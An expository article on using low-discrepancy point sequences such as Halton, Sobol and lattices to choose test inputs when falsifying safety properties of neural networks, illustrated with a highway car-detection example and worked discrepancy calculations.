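# Low-discrepancy sampling for testing neural networks against a safety property

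## The problem and the sequences used to solve it

Low-discrepancy sampling is a way of choosing points that fill a space more evenly than independent random draws, with fewer clumps and holes. It comes from numerical integration, where mathematicians estimate the average of a function from its values at a limited number of points. Researchers have used it since at least 2017 to choose test inputs for neural networks. A network that recognises cars, steers an aircraft or raises an alarm will receive many more inputs than anyone can check beforehand, so testers try a few hundred or a few thousand and look for errors. If those inputs leave part of the space empty, testers will miss any error that occurs only there.

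### One test with three adjustable quantities

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) tested neural networks that use a car's camera to detect another car ahead, as part of an emergency braking system. Their scene is a two-lane desert highway with a single car on it. Only the car's lateral position, its distance from the camera, and the brightness can change.

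A safety property is a checkable statement about the network that must hold for every input in a stated set. Here the set is every picture of this road with the car somewhere on it, and the statement is that the network detects the car.

It helps to give each test a score as well as a yes or no. The score is positive when the property holds and negative when it fails, and its size shows by how much. Detectors usually report a confidence, so one simple score is the confidence minus the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a confidence of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3, and a confidence of 0.35 gives −0.15. Papers that use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time, call the score robustness. If the property is that a car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle ahead, the score is the smallest distance during the drive, minus 5.

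Rescaling each of the three quantities to run from 0 to 1 makes every possible scene a point in a cube with sides of length 1, called the parameter space. Some papers call it the abstract space or the modification space. In the highway example, the point (0, 0, 0) stands for a car on the left, close to the camera, in a dark picture. At (1, 0, 0) the car is on the right instead, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away and in bright light. A generator turns each point into a picture for the network. The generator may be a full simulator or a simple program that pastes a resized car onto a photograph of a road.

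A counterexample is a tested input on which the property fails. Falsification is the search for a counterexample, and it does not try to prove that none exists. Counterexamples often lie close together. Suppose, for example, that a network misses every car in the far third of the distance range whenever the brightness is below 0.2. The points with distance above 2/3 and brightness below 0.2 then form a failure region, a connected part of the parameter space in which the property fails. This region takes up a fifteenth of the cube. Finding one point inside it is enough for falsification. Finding its boundary takes more tests but is more useful to an engineer who has to decide what to fix.

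The tester samples points from the cube because searching the pictures themselves is impractical. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1,800,000 colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible pictures, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. Nearly all of these pictures look like static, for which the property has no meaning. Even for a picture that looks like a road, somebody would have to judge whether it contains a car, whereas a tester who has placed the car with a generator already knows the right answer. However, the cube covers only what the generator can draw, in this case one road, one car and three kinds of change.

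*Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting procedure as a loop. The tester chooses a point in the parameter space, generates its picture, runs the network on the picture, and stores the point, the picture and the prediction together. The loop repeats until some condition holds, for example that the network has misclassified a picture, that the number of pictures has reached a limit, or that the points cover the space well enough. Because each point is stored with its result, the tester can then plot the failures inside the cube and see whether they cluster. Once the network and the generator are given, only the choice of points is left open.

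### Where to put 1,000 tests

Rendering costs time, so there is a budget, the number of tests the tester can afford. Say it is 1,000.

The obvious choice, a grid with ten values on each axis, gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 points but only ten different brightness values, each shared by a hundred pictures. If each point is at the centre of its small cube, those values are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the network fails whenever the brightness lies between 0.46 and 0.54, whatever the position of the car, all 1,000 tests miss the failure because the grid has no values between 0.45 and 0.55. A set of points with 1,000 different, evenly spread brightness values would have about 80 in the band where the network fails. This weakness matters in practice because a network's errors often depend mainly on one or two of the quantities, and nobody knows beforehand which.

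A grid also requires the tester to choose the number of tests in advance. The next larger cubic grid has 11 values per axis and 1,331 points, none of them among the original 1,000, so the tester would have to start again. The smallest finer centred grid that keeps the old points has 30 values per axis, or 27,000 points. If the tester runs the grid in its natural order and stops after 500 tests, half of the cube is untouched. Adding quantities quickly makes the grid coarser. LaValle (2020), in *Making good grids*, notes in the context of robot motion planning that the number of values per axis for *n* quantities is the *n*-th root of the budget, rounded down. With six quantities, 1,000 tests allow three values on each axis, which uses 729 tests and leaves 271 over.

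Uniform random sampling draws each point independently, with every part of the cube equally likely, and avoids both problems. Each point has a new value on every axis, and the tester can keep adding points until the budget runs out. But because the draws are independent, some points cluster and leave gaps elsewhere. With 1,000 random points in a cube divided into 1,000 equal cells, on average about 368 cells are empty and about 80 contain three or more points. Three points close together produce three renderings of almost the same scene.

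A low-discrepancy sequence is a list of points, computed without randomness, that fills the cube fairly evenly wherever the list is cut off. Each new point falls into one of the larger remaining gaps. A tester can stop either this kind of sequence or random sampling after any point, but the two differ in how evenly the points are spread at that moment. Dreossi and colleagues, in the braking study, slightly overstate the difference when they argue that a tester can stop a low-discrepancy sequence at any time once the results have settled, while random sampling needs many more computations between one stopping point and the next.

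### Two measures of evenness

To compare sets of points one needs a number for "evenly". The usual one is the star discrepancy. Take a box with one corner at the origin, and compare two things: the share of the points that lie inside the box, and the box's volume. For perfectly even points the two would be equal. The star discrepancy is the largest gap between them over all such boxes. For $N$ points in a cube of $s$ dimensions,

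$$D_N^* = \sup_{x \in [0,1]^s} \left| \frac{\text{number of points in } [0,x)}{N} - \text{volume of } [0,x) \right|.$$

On a line, the boxes are intervals from 0 to $x$. Take the four points 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. When $x$ is barely above 0, the interval has almost no length but contains one of the four points, so the gap is 0.25. The gap shrinks to zero as $x$ approaches 1/4, then jumps back to 0.25 when the interval includes the second point. The same happens at 1/2 and 3/4, so the star discrepancy is 0.25.

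Dispersion measures something else, the size of the largest hole. Ullrich, in *A lower bound for the dispersion on the torus* (2015), traces two versions of it: Hlawka introduced dispersion as the radius of the largest empty ball, and Rote and Tichy later recast it as the volume of the largest empty region of a chosen kind, such as a box with sides parallel to the axes. On a line the box version is simply the length of the longest stretch without a point. The two measures can disagree even there:

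| Points on the line | Star discrepancy | Longest empty stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Shifting the four evenly spaced points by an eighth halves the star discrepancy but doesn't change the longest hole. Adding a fifth point at 1/8 to the original four also leaves the longest hole unchanged, but it raises the star discrepancy because too many of the points are now near the left end. Only the bunched points in the last row do badly on both measures.

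In the cube the disagreement is larger. The centred 10 × 10 × 10 grid has a ball dispersion of 0.05 if one measures distance by the largest difference along any axis (the "balls" are then cubes), and LaValle gives a formula by which no other set of 1,000 points can do better. Its star discrepancy is nevertheless 0.143. The worst box is the one that reaches just past 0.95 on every axis: it contains all 1,000 points but only 0.857 of the volume. So the grid is the best possible set by one measure and a poor one by the other. LaValle, in *Relating dispersion and discrepancy* (2020), gives the general rule: low discrepancy implies low dispersion, and the reverse does not hold. Half of this is easy to see. An empty box of volume 0.1 has a tenth of the space and none of the points, which is already a discrepancy of 0.1 if one allows boxes that start anywhere. (The braking study in fact defines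 discrepancy over all boxes. On a line, that version is never smaller than the star discrepancy and never more than twice as large.)

The choice between the two kinds of dispersion also matters. The grid does badly on the box version, because the slab between two neighbouring layers of points is empty and takes up a tenth of the cube. Any set of $n$ points leaves an empty box of volume at least $1/(n+1)$, because if the cube is split into $n+1$ equal slabs, at least one must be empty (Aistleitner, Hinrichs and Rudolf, 2015, *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set*). The paper also quotes an upper bound on the largest empty box, which the well-known low-discrepancy constructions achieve. In three dimensions this bound is $24/n$, or 0.024 for 1,000 points, so the grid's empty slab is more than four times as large.

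Dispersion is the more direct measure for finding failure regions, because the samples miss a region exactly when it fits into a hole between them. Discrepancy is more relevant to estimates, such as the share of the cube in which the network fails.

### Reversing digits: van der Corput and Halton

In 1935 the Dutch mathematician J. G. van der Corput published the simplest low-discrepancy sequence, which fills the interval from 0 to 1. Its $n$th point is $n$ written in binary, with the digits reversed and placed after the binary point. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, which reverses to 011, so the sixth point is 0.011 in binary, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The sequence begins with the midpoint, 1/2, followed by the quarters, 1/4 and 3/4, and then the eighths, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8.

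LaValle, in *The van der Corput sequence* (2020), explains why reversing the binary digits works. Counting upwards changes the last digit at every step but rarely changes the first, so a tester who tries sixteen evenly spaced points in their natural order spends the first eight tests in the lower half. After reversal, the digit that changes at every step decides whether a point falls in the lower or upper half, so the sequence alternates between them. The tester also doesn't have to fix the number of points in advance.

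One can compute the evenness exactly. Faure, Kritzer and Pillichshammer (2015), in *From van der Corput to modern constructions of sequences for quasi-Monte Carlo rules*, give a rule found by Béjian and Faure. Write $D(N)$ for $N$ times the star discrepancy of the first $N$ points, counting from $n = 0$, whose point is 0. Then $D(1) = 1$, and

$$D(2N) = D(N), \qquad D(2N+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(D(N) + D(N+1) + 1\bigr).$$

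This gives $D(4) = 1$ and $D(5) = 1.75$, hence star discrepancies of 0.25 and 0.35. These match the first and third rows of the table above (the third row is the first five points of the sequence in order of size). Adding a point can therefore make the set less even. $D$ returns to its lowest value, 1, at each power of two and is higher in between. For 1,000 points the rule gives a star discrepancy of about 0.0025, whereas 1,000 independent random points on a line typically have about 0.03.

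J. H. Halton extended the idea to several dimensions in 1960. He used a different number base for each axis, base 2 for the first, base 3 for the second and base 5 for the third. The first seven points in bases 2 and 3 are:

| *n* | In base 2 | Reversed | In base 3 | Reversed | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | (1/2, 1/3) |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 | (1/4, 2/3) |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 10 | 0.01 | (3/4, 1/9) |
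| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 11 | 0.11 | (1/8, 4/9) |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 12 | 0.21 | (5/8, 7/9) |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 20 | 0.02 | (3/8, 2/9) |
| 7 | 111 | 0.111 | 21 | 0.12 | (7/8, 5/9) |

For the highway scene, 7 is written as 12 in base 5, which reverses to 0.21, or 11/25 as an ordinary fraction. The seventh test is the point (7/8, 5/9, 11/25), which represents a picture of slightly less than medium brightness with a car well to the right and slightly more than halfway to the far end.

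The bases must have no common factor. Faure and colleagues state that the points otherwise do not fill the space evenly. With base 2 on both axes, for example, each point's two coordinates would be equal, so all the points would lie on the diagonal. With bases 2 and 3, if the square is divided into halves horizontally and thirds vertically, any six consecutive points fall into six different cells, as in the first six rows of the table. The halves repeat every two steps and the thirds every three, so a combination recurs only after six.

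Halton points have a problem when the bases are large. With bases 17 and 19, for example, the first sixteen points, (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on, all lie on one straight line. The usual fix is to scramble the digits with a fixed permutation before reversing them. LaValle, in *Low-discrepancy sampling methods* (2020), warns that the performance of plain Halton points degrades substantially in higher dimensions, for example beyond ten. This is not a problem in three dimensions.

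The star discrepancy of Halton points falls at a rate of $(\log N)^s/N$ as their number $N$ grows, where $s$ is the number of dimensions. For random points it falls more slowly, at about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A low-discrepancy sequence is one that reaches the $(\log N)^s/N$ rate. This rate is provably the best possible in one dimension. In two or more dimensions it is the fastest rate achieved so far, and whether a faster one exists is an open question.

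The rate describes discrepancy for large numbers of points, though, and 1,000 points is not a large number in three dimensions. An upper bound by Niederreiter, quoted by Faure and colleagues, is about 0.63 for the first 1,000 Halton points in bases 2, 3 and 5. The plain grid's discrepancy is 0.143, so the bound doesn't show whether 1,000 Halton points do better than the grid. The true discrepancy is generally much smaller than such bounds, and LaValle says it is, with high probability, lower than that of random samples.

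### Lattices

A lattice is a grid whose axes need not be at right angles. The usual recipe for $m$ points takes the *i*-th point to be

$$\bigl(i/m,\ \{i\alpha_1\},\ \ldots,\ \{i\alpha_{s-1}\}\bigr),$$

where the $\alpha$s are irrational numbers and the curly brackets mean the fractional part, what is left after dropping the whole number. In two dimensions with $m = 5$ and the golden ratio 1.618… as $\alpha$, the points for $i = 1$ to 4 are (0.2, 0.618), (0.4, 0.236), (0.6, 0.854) and (0.8, 0.472). Because $\alpha$ is irrational, the second coordinate never repeats a value, and with a well-chosen $\alpha$ such as the golden ratio the values also keep their distance from one another.

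The highway scene needs two irrational numbers, say the square roots of 2 and 3. With $m = 1{,}000$ the first three tests are (0.001, 0.414, 0.732), (0.002, 0.828, 0.464) and (0.003, 0.243, 0.196). The distance and the brightness vary widely from one test to the next, but the lateral position moves from left to right in steps of a thousandth, so a tester who stops after 500 points has never placed the car on the right half of the road. The braking study uses both this recipe and Halton's sequence, but the claim that one can stop at any point holds only for Halton's sequence. LaValle notes that lattices have historically required the number of points in advance, and that interest is growing in extensible lattices, which are infinite sequences. The simplest way to get one is to replace $i/m$ with the fractional part of $i$ times another irrational number.

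### Sobol points and Latin hypercubes

The Sobol sequence, which Ilya Sobol introduced in 1967, uses base 2 on every axis. It avoids placing every point on the diagonal by giving each axis its own list of binary fractions. The binary digits of $n$ determine which fractions to use from each list, and these are combined digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 and 1 make 0. The list 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 gives van der Corput's reversal, and the list 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 gives the same values in a different order. With the first list on one axis and the second on the other, the points from $n = 0$ to 7 are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4), (3/4, 1/4), (1/8, 5/8), (5/8, 1/8), (3/8, 3/8) and (7/8, 7/8).

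The lists have to satisfy a rule about small boxes. A dyadic interval comes from halving the line repeatedly, such as [0, 1/2), [1/2, 3/4) or [3/8, 1/2). A dyadic box has a dyadic interval on every side. The square can be cut into eight dyadic boxes of the same size and shape in four ways, as tall strips, flat strips, 1/2 by 1/4 rectangles or 1/4 by 1/2 rectangles. In all four cases, each box contains exactly one of the eight points above.

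In the general form given by Aistleitner and colleagues, a set of $2^m$ points in $d$ dimensions is a $(t, m, d)$-net if every dyadic box of volume $2^{t-m}$ contains exactly $2^t$ points. A smaller $t$ is better because this balance is then exact for smaller boxes. Sobol points follow the same pattern in three dimensions, so each dyadic box of a given small volume contains the same number of points, whether the box is long in distance and narrow in brightness or the reverse. The balance is exact when the number of points is a power of two, which is a reason to run 1,024 tests instead of a planned 1,000.

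Latin hypercube sampling is a related method that keeps part of this even coverage with less effort. For 1,000 tests, it cuts each axis into 1,000 equal slices, shuffles the slices of each axis separately, and matches them up so that every slice of every axis contains exactly one test. This fixes the grid's weakness on single axes, since there are now 1,000 different brightness values. It does not control combinations, so an unlucky shuffle can put most of the dark pictures together with near cars and leave dark scenes with distant cars almost untested. As with the grid, the number of tests is fixed from the start, because once all 1,000 slices are full, none is left for another test.

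## What even spacing guarantees, worked on a small example

The highway scene is easier to draw with only two adjustable quantities, the distance of the car and the brightness of the picture. The parameter space is then a square with sides of 1. Suppose the network misses the car in every scene inside a smaller square with sides of 1/8 and detects it everywhere else. The failing square takes up 1/64 of the parameter space, and the tester does not know where it is.

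### Hitting the failing square

Cut the unit square into 64 equal cells, like a chessboard, and suppose that the failing square is one of them. The first 64 Sobol points put exactly one point in each cell, so exactly one test fails, whichever cell it is. A random point misses the failing square with probability 63/64, and 64 independent random points all miss it with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{64} \approx 0.365.$$

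More than a third of such random runs would therefore find no failures. The Sobol result depends on including the first point, (0, 0). A tester who skips that point because the scene seems too extreme, and uses the next 64 instead, leaves the corner cell empty. Skipping a whole block of 64 points does no harm, because the next block also fills every cell.

Real failure regions do not line up with the squares of a chessboard. If the failing square covers distances from 0.45 to 0.575 and brightnesses from 0.55 to 0.675, all 64 Sobol points miss it and leave an even larger gap around it. The largest empty square among the points has sides of 7/32 and about three times the area of the failing square.

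With 256 Sobol points, the tester is certain to hit the failing square wherever it lies. Each cell of a finer grid, with cells of side 1/16, contains one of these points. The failing square is two cells wide along each axis, so it always contains at least one whole cell and therefore a point. The probability that 256 random points all miss the square is $(63/64)^{256}$, about 1.8%.

A square is a convenient shape for a grid too. A centred grid of 8 × 8 points has gaps of 1/8 on each axis, so it hits every square of side 1/8 with only 64 tests. The grid's weakness shows when the failure depends on one quantity alone. For 64 tests:

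| Failure region | Centred grid | Sobol points | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of side 1/8, on the chessboard | certain hit | certain hit | 36.5% chance of a miss |
| Square of side 1/8, anywhere | certain hit | can miss | 36.5% chance of a miss |
| Band of brightness 1/32 wide, at any distance | can miss | certain hit | 13.1% chance of a miss |

A tester who knew that the failure region was roughly square could use the grid, but testers rarely know this.

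### The same number of hits, with less fluctuation

Even spacing does not make a test more likely to fail. With 256 tests and a failing share of 1/64, random sampling produces four failures on average, and so do the Sobol points when averaged over all positions of the failing square (letting it wrap around the edges). The two methods differ in how much the count varies around four. The Sobol count is exactly four when the failing square lines up with a square of the chessboard. Otherwise, the failing square contains at least one whole cell of the finer board and touches at most nine, so the count is between one and nine. The random count has a standard deviation of about 2. About one random run in 55 has no failures, and roughly one in twenty has eight or more.

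For a region of any shape, the share of random points that land in it equals the region's volume on average, and the variance of that share falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of points $N$ grows (Clément, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *On the optimization of discrepancy measures*).

The difference matters more when the network has several separate faults. Suppose it fails in ten of the 64 chessboard cells. With 64 tests, both methods produce ten failing tests on average. The Sobol points find all ten cells, while random points find 6.3 of them on average and hit some more than once.

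It also follows that a tester shouldn't read much into a single comparison in which, say, 3% of Halton tests fail against 2% of random ones, because the gap may be random fluctuation. To raise the share of failing tests on purpose, a tester has to use earlier results, for example by placing new tests near known failures, and a fixed sequence does not do that.

### More dimensions

The argument for 256 points carries over to $d$ adjustable quantities. A failing cube of side $s$ always contains a whole cell of side $s/2$, provided that $2/s$ is a whole number. The points are certain to hit the cube once every such cell contains a point, and this takes at least $(2/s)^d$ points. With the same budget, random sampling misses the cube with probability

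$$(1-s^d)^{(2/s)^d} \approx e^{-2^d},$$

which is 13.5%, 1.8% and 0.03% for one, two and three dimensions. The approximation is close when $s^d$ is small. For a cube of side 1/8 the numbers are:

| Dimensions | Tests to fill every cell of side 1/16 | Chance that as many random tests miss | Random tests for a 99% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11.8% | 35 |
| 2 | 256 | 1.8% | 293 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.03% | 2,356 |
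| 4 | 65,536 | 0.00001% | 18,861 |

In three or more dimensions, random sampling reaches a 99% chance of hitting the cube with fewer tests than the guarantee requires. A tester who accepts a small chance of missing the cube gains little from the guarantee in four or more dimensions, and in six it would require almost 17 million tests.

In one and two dimensions, the Sobol sequence puts a point in every cell with the minimum of $(2/s)^d$ tests. In three dimensions, its balance is slightly coarser ($t = 1$ in the notation for nets), and the net property guarantees a point in every cell only after twice as many tests. A tester who fixes the number of tests $N$ in advance can avoid the doubling by using $i/N$ for one axis and two-dimensional Sobol points for the other two.

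The cell argument gives only a guarantee, and actual coverage can be better. On a line, the argument requires 16 points to be sure of hitting an interval of length 1/8, but the first eight van der Corput points already do it, because their gaps are exactly 1/8. In the square, it guarantees only that 64 Sobol points hit every square of side 1/4, but the largest empty square they leave has side 7/32. The centred grid is the extreme case. It hits every cube of side $s$ with $(1/s)^d$ points, whereas that many random points have about a 37% chance of missing a given cube in any dimension. So the percentages in the table shrink partly because the proof requires more points than necessary, and even spacing can still help in higher dimensions.

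*Critical Hyper-Parameters* (Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) studies a closely related problem, choosing a neural network's training settings by trying many combinations at once. The target is a small region of good settings instead of a failure region. The paper proves that, for any fixed level of confidence, the distance from a target to the nearest point shrinks at the same rate, $n^{-1/d}$, for random points, a randomly shifted grid and randomly shifted low-discrepancy points, and only the constant factor differs. If the bound must hold with certainty, grids and low-discrepancy points still have one at this rate, but random points have none, because a random draw could put every point in the same corner.

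### Estimating how much of the space fails

Testers often also want the share of the parameter space in which the property fails. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the test at point $x$ fails and 0 if it passes. The failing share is the average of $f$ over the whole space, and the tester estimates it by the average over the $N$ tests. The classical bound on the error is the Koksma–Hlawka inequality:

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) - \int f(x)\,dx\right| \le D_N^* \cdot V(f).$$

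The first factor on the right is the star discrepancy of the points, which measures how unevenly they are spaced. The second is the Hardy–Krause variation of $f$, which measures how much the function goes up and down and doesn't depend on the points.

On a line, the variation of $f$ is the total amount it rises and falls. If the network fails on one interval in the middle of the range, $f$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back, so the variation is 2. The four centred points 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 have a star discrepancy of 0.125, so the estimate is off by at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. For example, if the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.35, all four tests pass, so the estimate is 0 and the error is 0.2.

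In the highway example from the previous section, the failure region, with distance above 2/3 and brightness below 0.2, takes up 6.7% of the cube. It is what remains when one box with a corner at the origin is cut out of another, so the error in the estimate is at most twice the star discrepancy. *Generating Point Sets of Low Star Discrepancy by Optimizing Kronecker Constructions* (Ait Abderrahim, Doerr and Durand, 2026) gives a star discrepancy of 0.00836 for the first 1,000 Sobol points in three dimensions, so the estimate is certain to lie between 5.0% and 8.3%. With 1,000 random points, the estimate lies within about 1.5 percentage points of the truth in 95% of runs, a range about as wide as the certain one.

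The bound breaks down when the edge of the failure region is slanted. In two dimensions, the main part of the variation is found by cutting the square into small rectangles. For each rectangle, one takes the value of $f$ at the upper right corner, subtracts the values at the upper left and lower right, and adds the value at the lower left. This part of the variation is the largest total size of these results over all ways of cutting. For a failing rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, only the small rectangles at its four corners contribute, so the total is 4 however finely one cuts. Suppose instead that the network fails below the diagonal from the upper left to the lower right of the square. Each small rectangle on the diagonal or just below it then contributes 1. A 10 × 10 cut gives a total of 19, and a 100 × 100 cut gives 199. The total keeps growing as the cut gets finer, so the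 variation is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the error.

Brandolini, Colzani and colleagues (2011), in *On Koksma-Hlawka inequality*, state that for convex regions with flat faces, the variation is finite only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Curved edges make the variation infinite, as slanted ones do. *On functions of bounded variation* (2015) describes the unbounded variation of many functions of practical interest as a severe drawback for numerical integration. Even an axis-parallel box can have a large variation in many dimensions. According to *Functions of bounded variation, signed measures, and a general Koksma-Hlawka inequality* (2014), the box that covers the upper half of every axis has variation $2^d - 1$ in $d$ dimensions, which is 7 in three dimensions and 1,023 in ten.

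The error can be small even when the bound is infinite, but the advantage over random points can vanish. With the failure region below the diagonal, 28 of the first 64 Sobol points fall inside it and seven lie exactly on its edge. The true value is 50%, and the estimate is 43.8% if the edge points count as passes or 54.7% if they count as failures. The larger error, 6.25 percentage points, equals the standard deviation of an estimate from 64 random points. This diagonal is an unusually bad case because so many points lie on it. If the network instead fails in the lower half of the distance range, 32 of the 64 points fall inside the failure region and the estimate is exactly right.

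Brandolini and colleagues prove weaker guarantees that do cover such shapes. Some sets of points have an error that falls at the rate $N^{-2/(d+1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, for every convex region in the cube. In two dimensions this is $N^{-2/3}$, faster than random sampling. In three it is $N^{-1/2}$, the same as random sampling, and in higher dimensions it is slower. For a single region with flat faces the rate is again close to $1/N$, but the points have to suit the directions of the faces, so the tester would have to know the region beforehand. If the network's score is smooth, the inequality does apply to its average, but an average score is less useful than the share of inputs that fail, since many comfortable passes can hide a few bad failures.

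### When the faster rate starts to matter

Where the inequality applies, the error of low-discrepancy points falls at the rate $(\log N)^d/N$, against $1/\sqrt{N}$ for random points. The first is far smaller for very large $N$, but for the numbers of tests that people can run, the formula taken literally favours random points. With natural logarithms, the two expressions are equal at about $N = 5{,}500$ for $d = 2$, $2.4 \times 10^7$ for $d = 3$, and $2 \times 10^{11}$ for $d = 4$.

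These crossing points are a poor guide to practice because both expressions leave out constant factors. At 1,000 points in three dimensions, $(\log N)^3/N$ is 0.33 and $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.032. The measured star discrepancy of the Sobol points is 0.0084, about a fortieth of the first expression. On a line, 1,000 random points typically have a discrepancy of about 0.03, and random points in three dimensions do no better. The Sobol points are thus at least three times as even as random points, even though 1,000 points is less than 1/20,000 of the number at the crossing point.

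However, the discrepancy sometimes increases as points are added. In the same measurements, the Sobol value rises from 0.00836 at 1,000 points to 0.00853 at 1,250, and it does so again between 2,000 and 2,500. This agrees with the earlier advice to choose a number of points that is a power of two.

### Effective dimension

A scene generator may have ten or more adjustable quantities, and the calculations above suggest that no practical number of samples can fill such a space. Results are often better than that because only a few quantities matter. *Message-Passing Monte Carlo* (Rusch, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) describes the effective dimension as the number of dimensions that account for most of a problem's variability. In its example of pricing a financial option with 32 variables, more than 97% of the variability comes from variables acting alone, in pairs or in threes.

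*Neural Low-Discrepancy Sequences* (Van Huffel, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses an engineering formula for the flow of water through a borehole. The formula has eight inputs, but its output depends mostly on one, the borehole's radius. The radius alone accounts for about 83% of the variance in the flow, or about 87% including its interactions with the other inputs.

Suppose a driving network with eight adjustable quantities fails only in a narrow band of brightness. Five hundred Sobol points have 500 different brightness values, and they hit every band that spans at least 1/256 of the brightness range, regardless of the other seven quantities. Bousquet and colleagues prove more generally that coverage depends on the number of quantities that matter for random, Halton and Hammersley points (Halton points with $i/N$ on one axis), but on the total number of quantities for a grid.

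The order of the axes also matters, because in a Halton sequence a later axis has a larger base and takes longer to fill. The thirteenth axis uses base 41, so its values begin 1/41, 2/41, 3/41 and so on, and the first twenty tests all lie in the lower half of its range. Bousquet and colleagues therefore advise giving the smallest bases to the quantities most likely to matter. Even when the effective dimension is low, some pairs of Halton coordinates are correlated, and Sobol generators support only a limited number of axes because they need a stored list for each one.

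### Error bars from random shifts and scrambling

A fixed set of points gives a single estimate and no indication of its error. With independent random points, the tester can calculate a standard error from the results, but the usual formula doesn't apply to low-discrepancy points because they are not independent. The tester can address this by adding a little randomness while keeping the even spacing.

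The simplest way to randomize the points is to add the same random vector to all of them, subtracting 1 from any coordinate that passes 1. Each point is then equally likely to land anywhere, so the estimate is right on average, and the points keep their positions relative to one another. The tester can repeat this with several independent shifts and use the spread of the resulting estimates to judge how large the error is.

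If a network fails on an interval of length 0.3 within a line of length 1, the fraction of test points that fail estimates that length. When four points spaced 1/4 apart are shifted together by a random amount, the interval contains one point with probability 0.8 or two with probability 0.2. The estimate is therefore 0.25 or 0.5, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.23 for four independent random points. If five independent shifts give estimates of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their mean is 0.3 and their standard error is 0.05, about half that of 20 random tests.

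If the tester had used all 20 tests as one evenly spaced set, six points would have landed in the interval whatever the shift, and the estimate would have been exactly 0.3. But the tester could not have known it was exact, because a single set gives no error bar. Splitting a fixed number of tests into many small sets makes the error bar more reliable but the estimate less accurate.

A shift also moves the points off the chessboard, so 64 shifted Sobol points may leave some cells empty. (The guarantee for 256 points and a square anywhere still holds, because it does not depend on alignment.) Scrambling, which Art Owen introduced in 1995, avoids the empty cells. The tester tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two halves of an axis, then a separate coin for each half to decide whether to swap its quarters, and so on down to the finest level, independently on each axis. Each swap turns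 dyadic boxes into other dyadic boxes, so every box still contains the right number of points, and each single point is still uniformly distributed. Van Huffel and colleagues compared plain and scrambled Sobol points in four dimensions using an averaged version of discrepancy. At 1,000 points, it was 0.000972 for plain Sobol and averaged 0.000965 over 32 scrambled versions, so scrambling did not make the points less even in this test.

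### What a clean test run shows

Suppose that a tester runs 1,000 tests and none of them fails. What this shows depends on how the tester chose the points.

Suppose a network passes 1,000 tests at independent random points. If $p$ is the failing share of the parameter space, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failing share is below about 0.3%. In general, the 95% limit after $N$ clean tests is about $3/N$, which is known as the rule of three. It holds for any shape of failure region and any number of dimensions. The rule doesn't locate any remaining failures, and the failing share weights every part of the parameter box equally. If dark scenes are common on the road but rare in the box, the chance of failure on the road can be much higher than 0.3%.

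The rule of three does not apply to a fixed low-discrepancy set, because nothing about the set is random. The tester can instead rule out every failure region that is too big to fit between the points. With the bound of $24/n$ for three dimensions from the previous section, a clean run of 1,000 points rules out any failing box that has sides parallel to the axes and fills more than 2.4% of the cube. This conclusion is certain but weak, since 1,000 random points would miss a given box of that size with a probability of only about 3 in 100 billion. The largest empty box may be much smaller than the bound, and the tester can compute its size for the points used.

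The box condition is the more serious limit. A thin slanted sheet, or many separate specks, can take up much more than 2.4% of the cube without containing a box that fills 2.4% of it. For any fixed sequence, Bousquet and colleagues construct a function that has one value in tiny neighbourhoods of the points and another everywhere else. A network that passed only in those neighbourhoods would pass every test. A network is unlikely to behave like this by accident, but a developer who knew the test points and trained on those pictures could come closer to it.

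A random shift moves all the points together, so against the worst possible shape of failing region, a shifted set of 100 points offers no more protection than one random test. If the region can have any shape and ten sets of 100 points, each with its own shift, find no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failing share is below 26%.

| 1,000 clean tests in three dimensions | What the tester can rule out | Confidence |
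|---|---|---|
| Independent random points | any region with more than 0.3% of the volume | 95% |
| Fixed low-discrepancy points | axis-parallel boxes with more than 2.4% of the volume | certain |
| Ten shifted sets of 100 points | any region with more than 26% of the volume | 95% |
| Centred 10 × 10 × 10 grid | cubes of side 1/10 or more | certain |

The limits in the table differ mainly because they apply to failure regions of different shapes. The grid rules out a failing cube with 0.1% of the volume, but not a failing slab between two of its layers, which has almost 10%. A tester who cares most about a defensible number for the failing share should use independent random points. Even spacing is better suited to mapping failures that form solid regions.

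### Point sets found by optimisation

The classical sequences come from number theory and were designed to work well as the number of points goes to infinity. Since 2024, several groups have used computers to search for better points at the sizes people use in practice. The search is hard enough that mathematicians know the sets with the lowest possible star discrepancy only for up to 21 points in two dimensions and 8 in three, and the 8-point case in three dimensions took about 18 days of computation.

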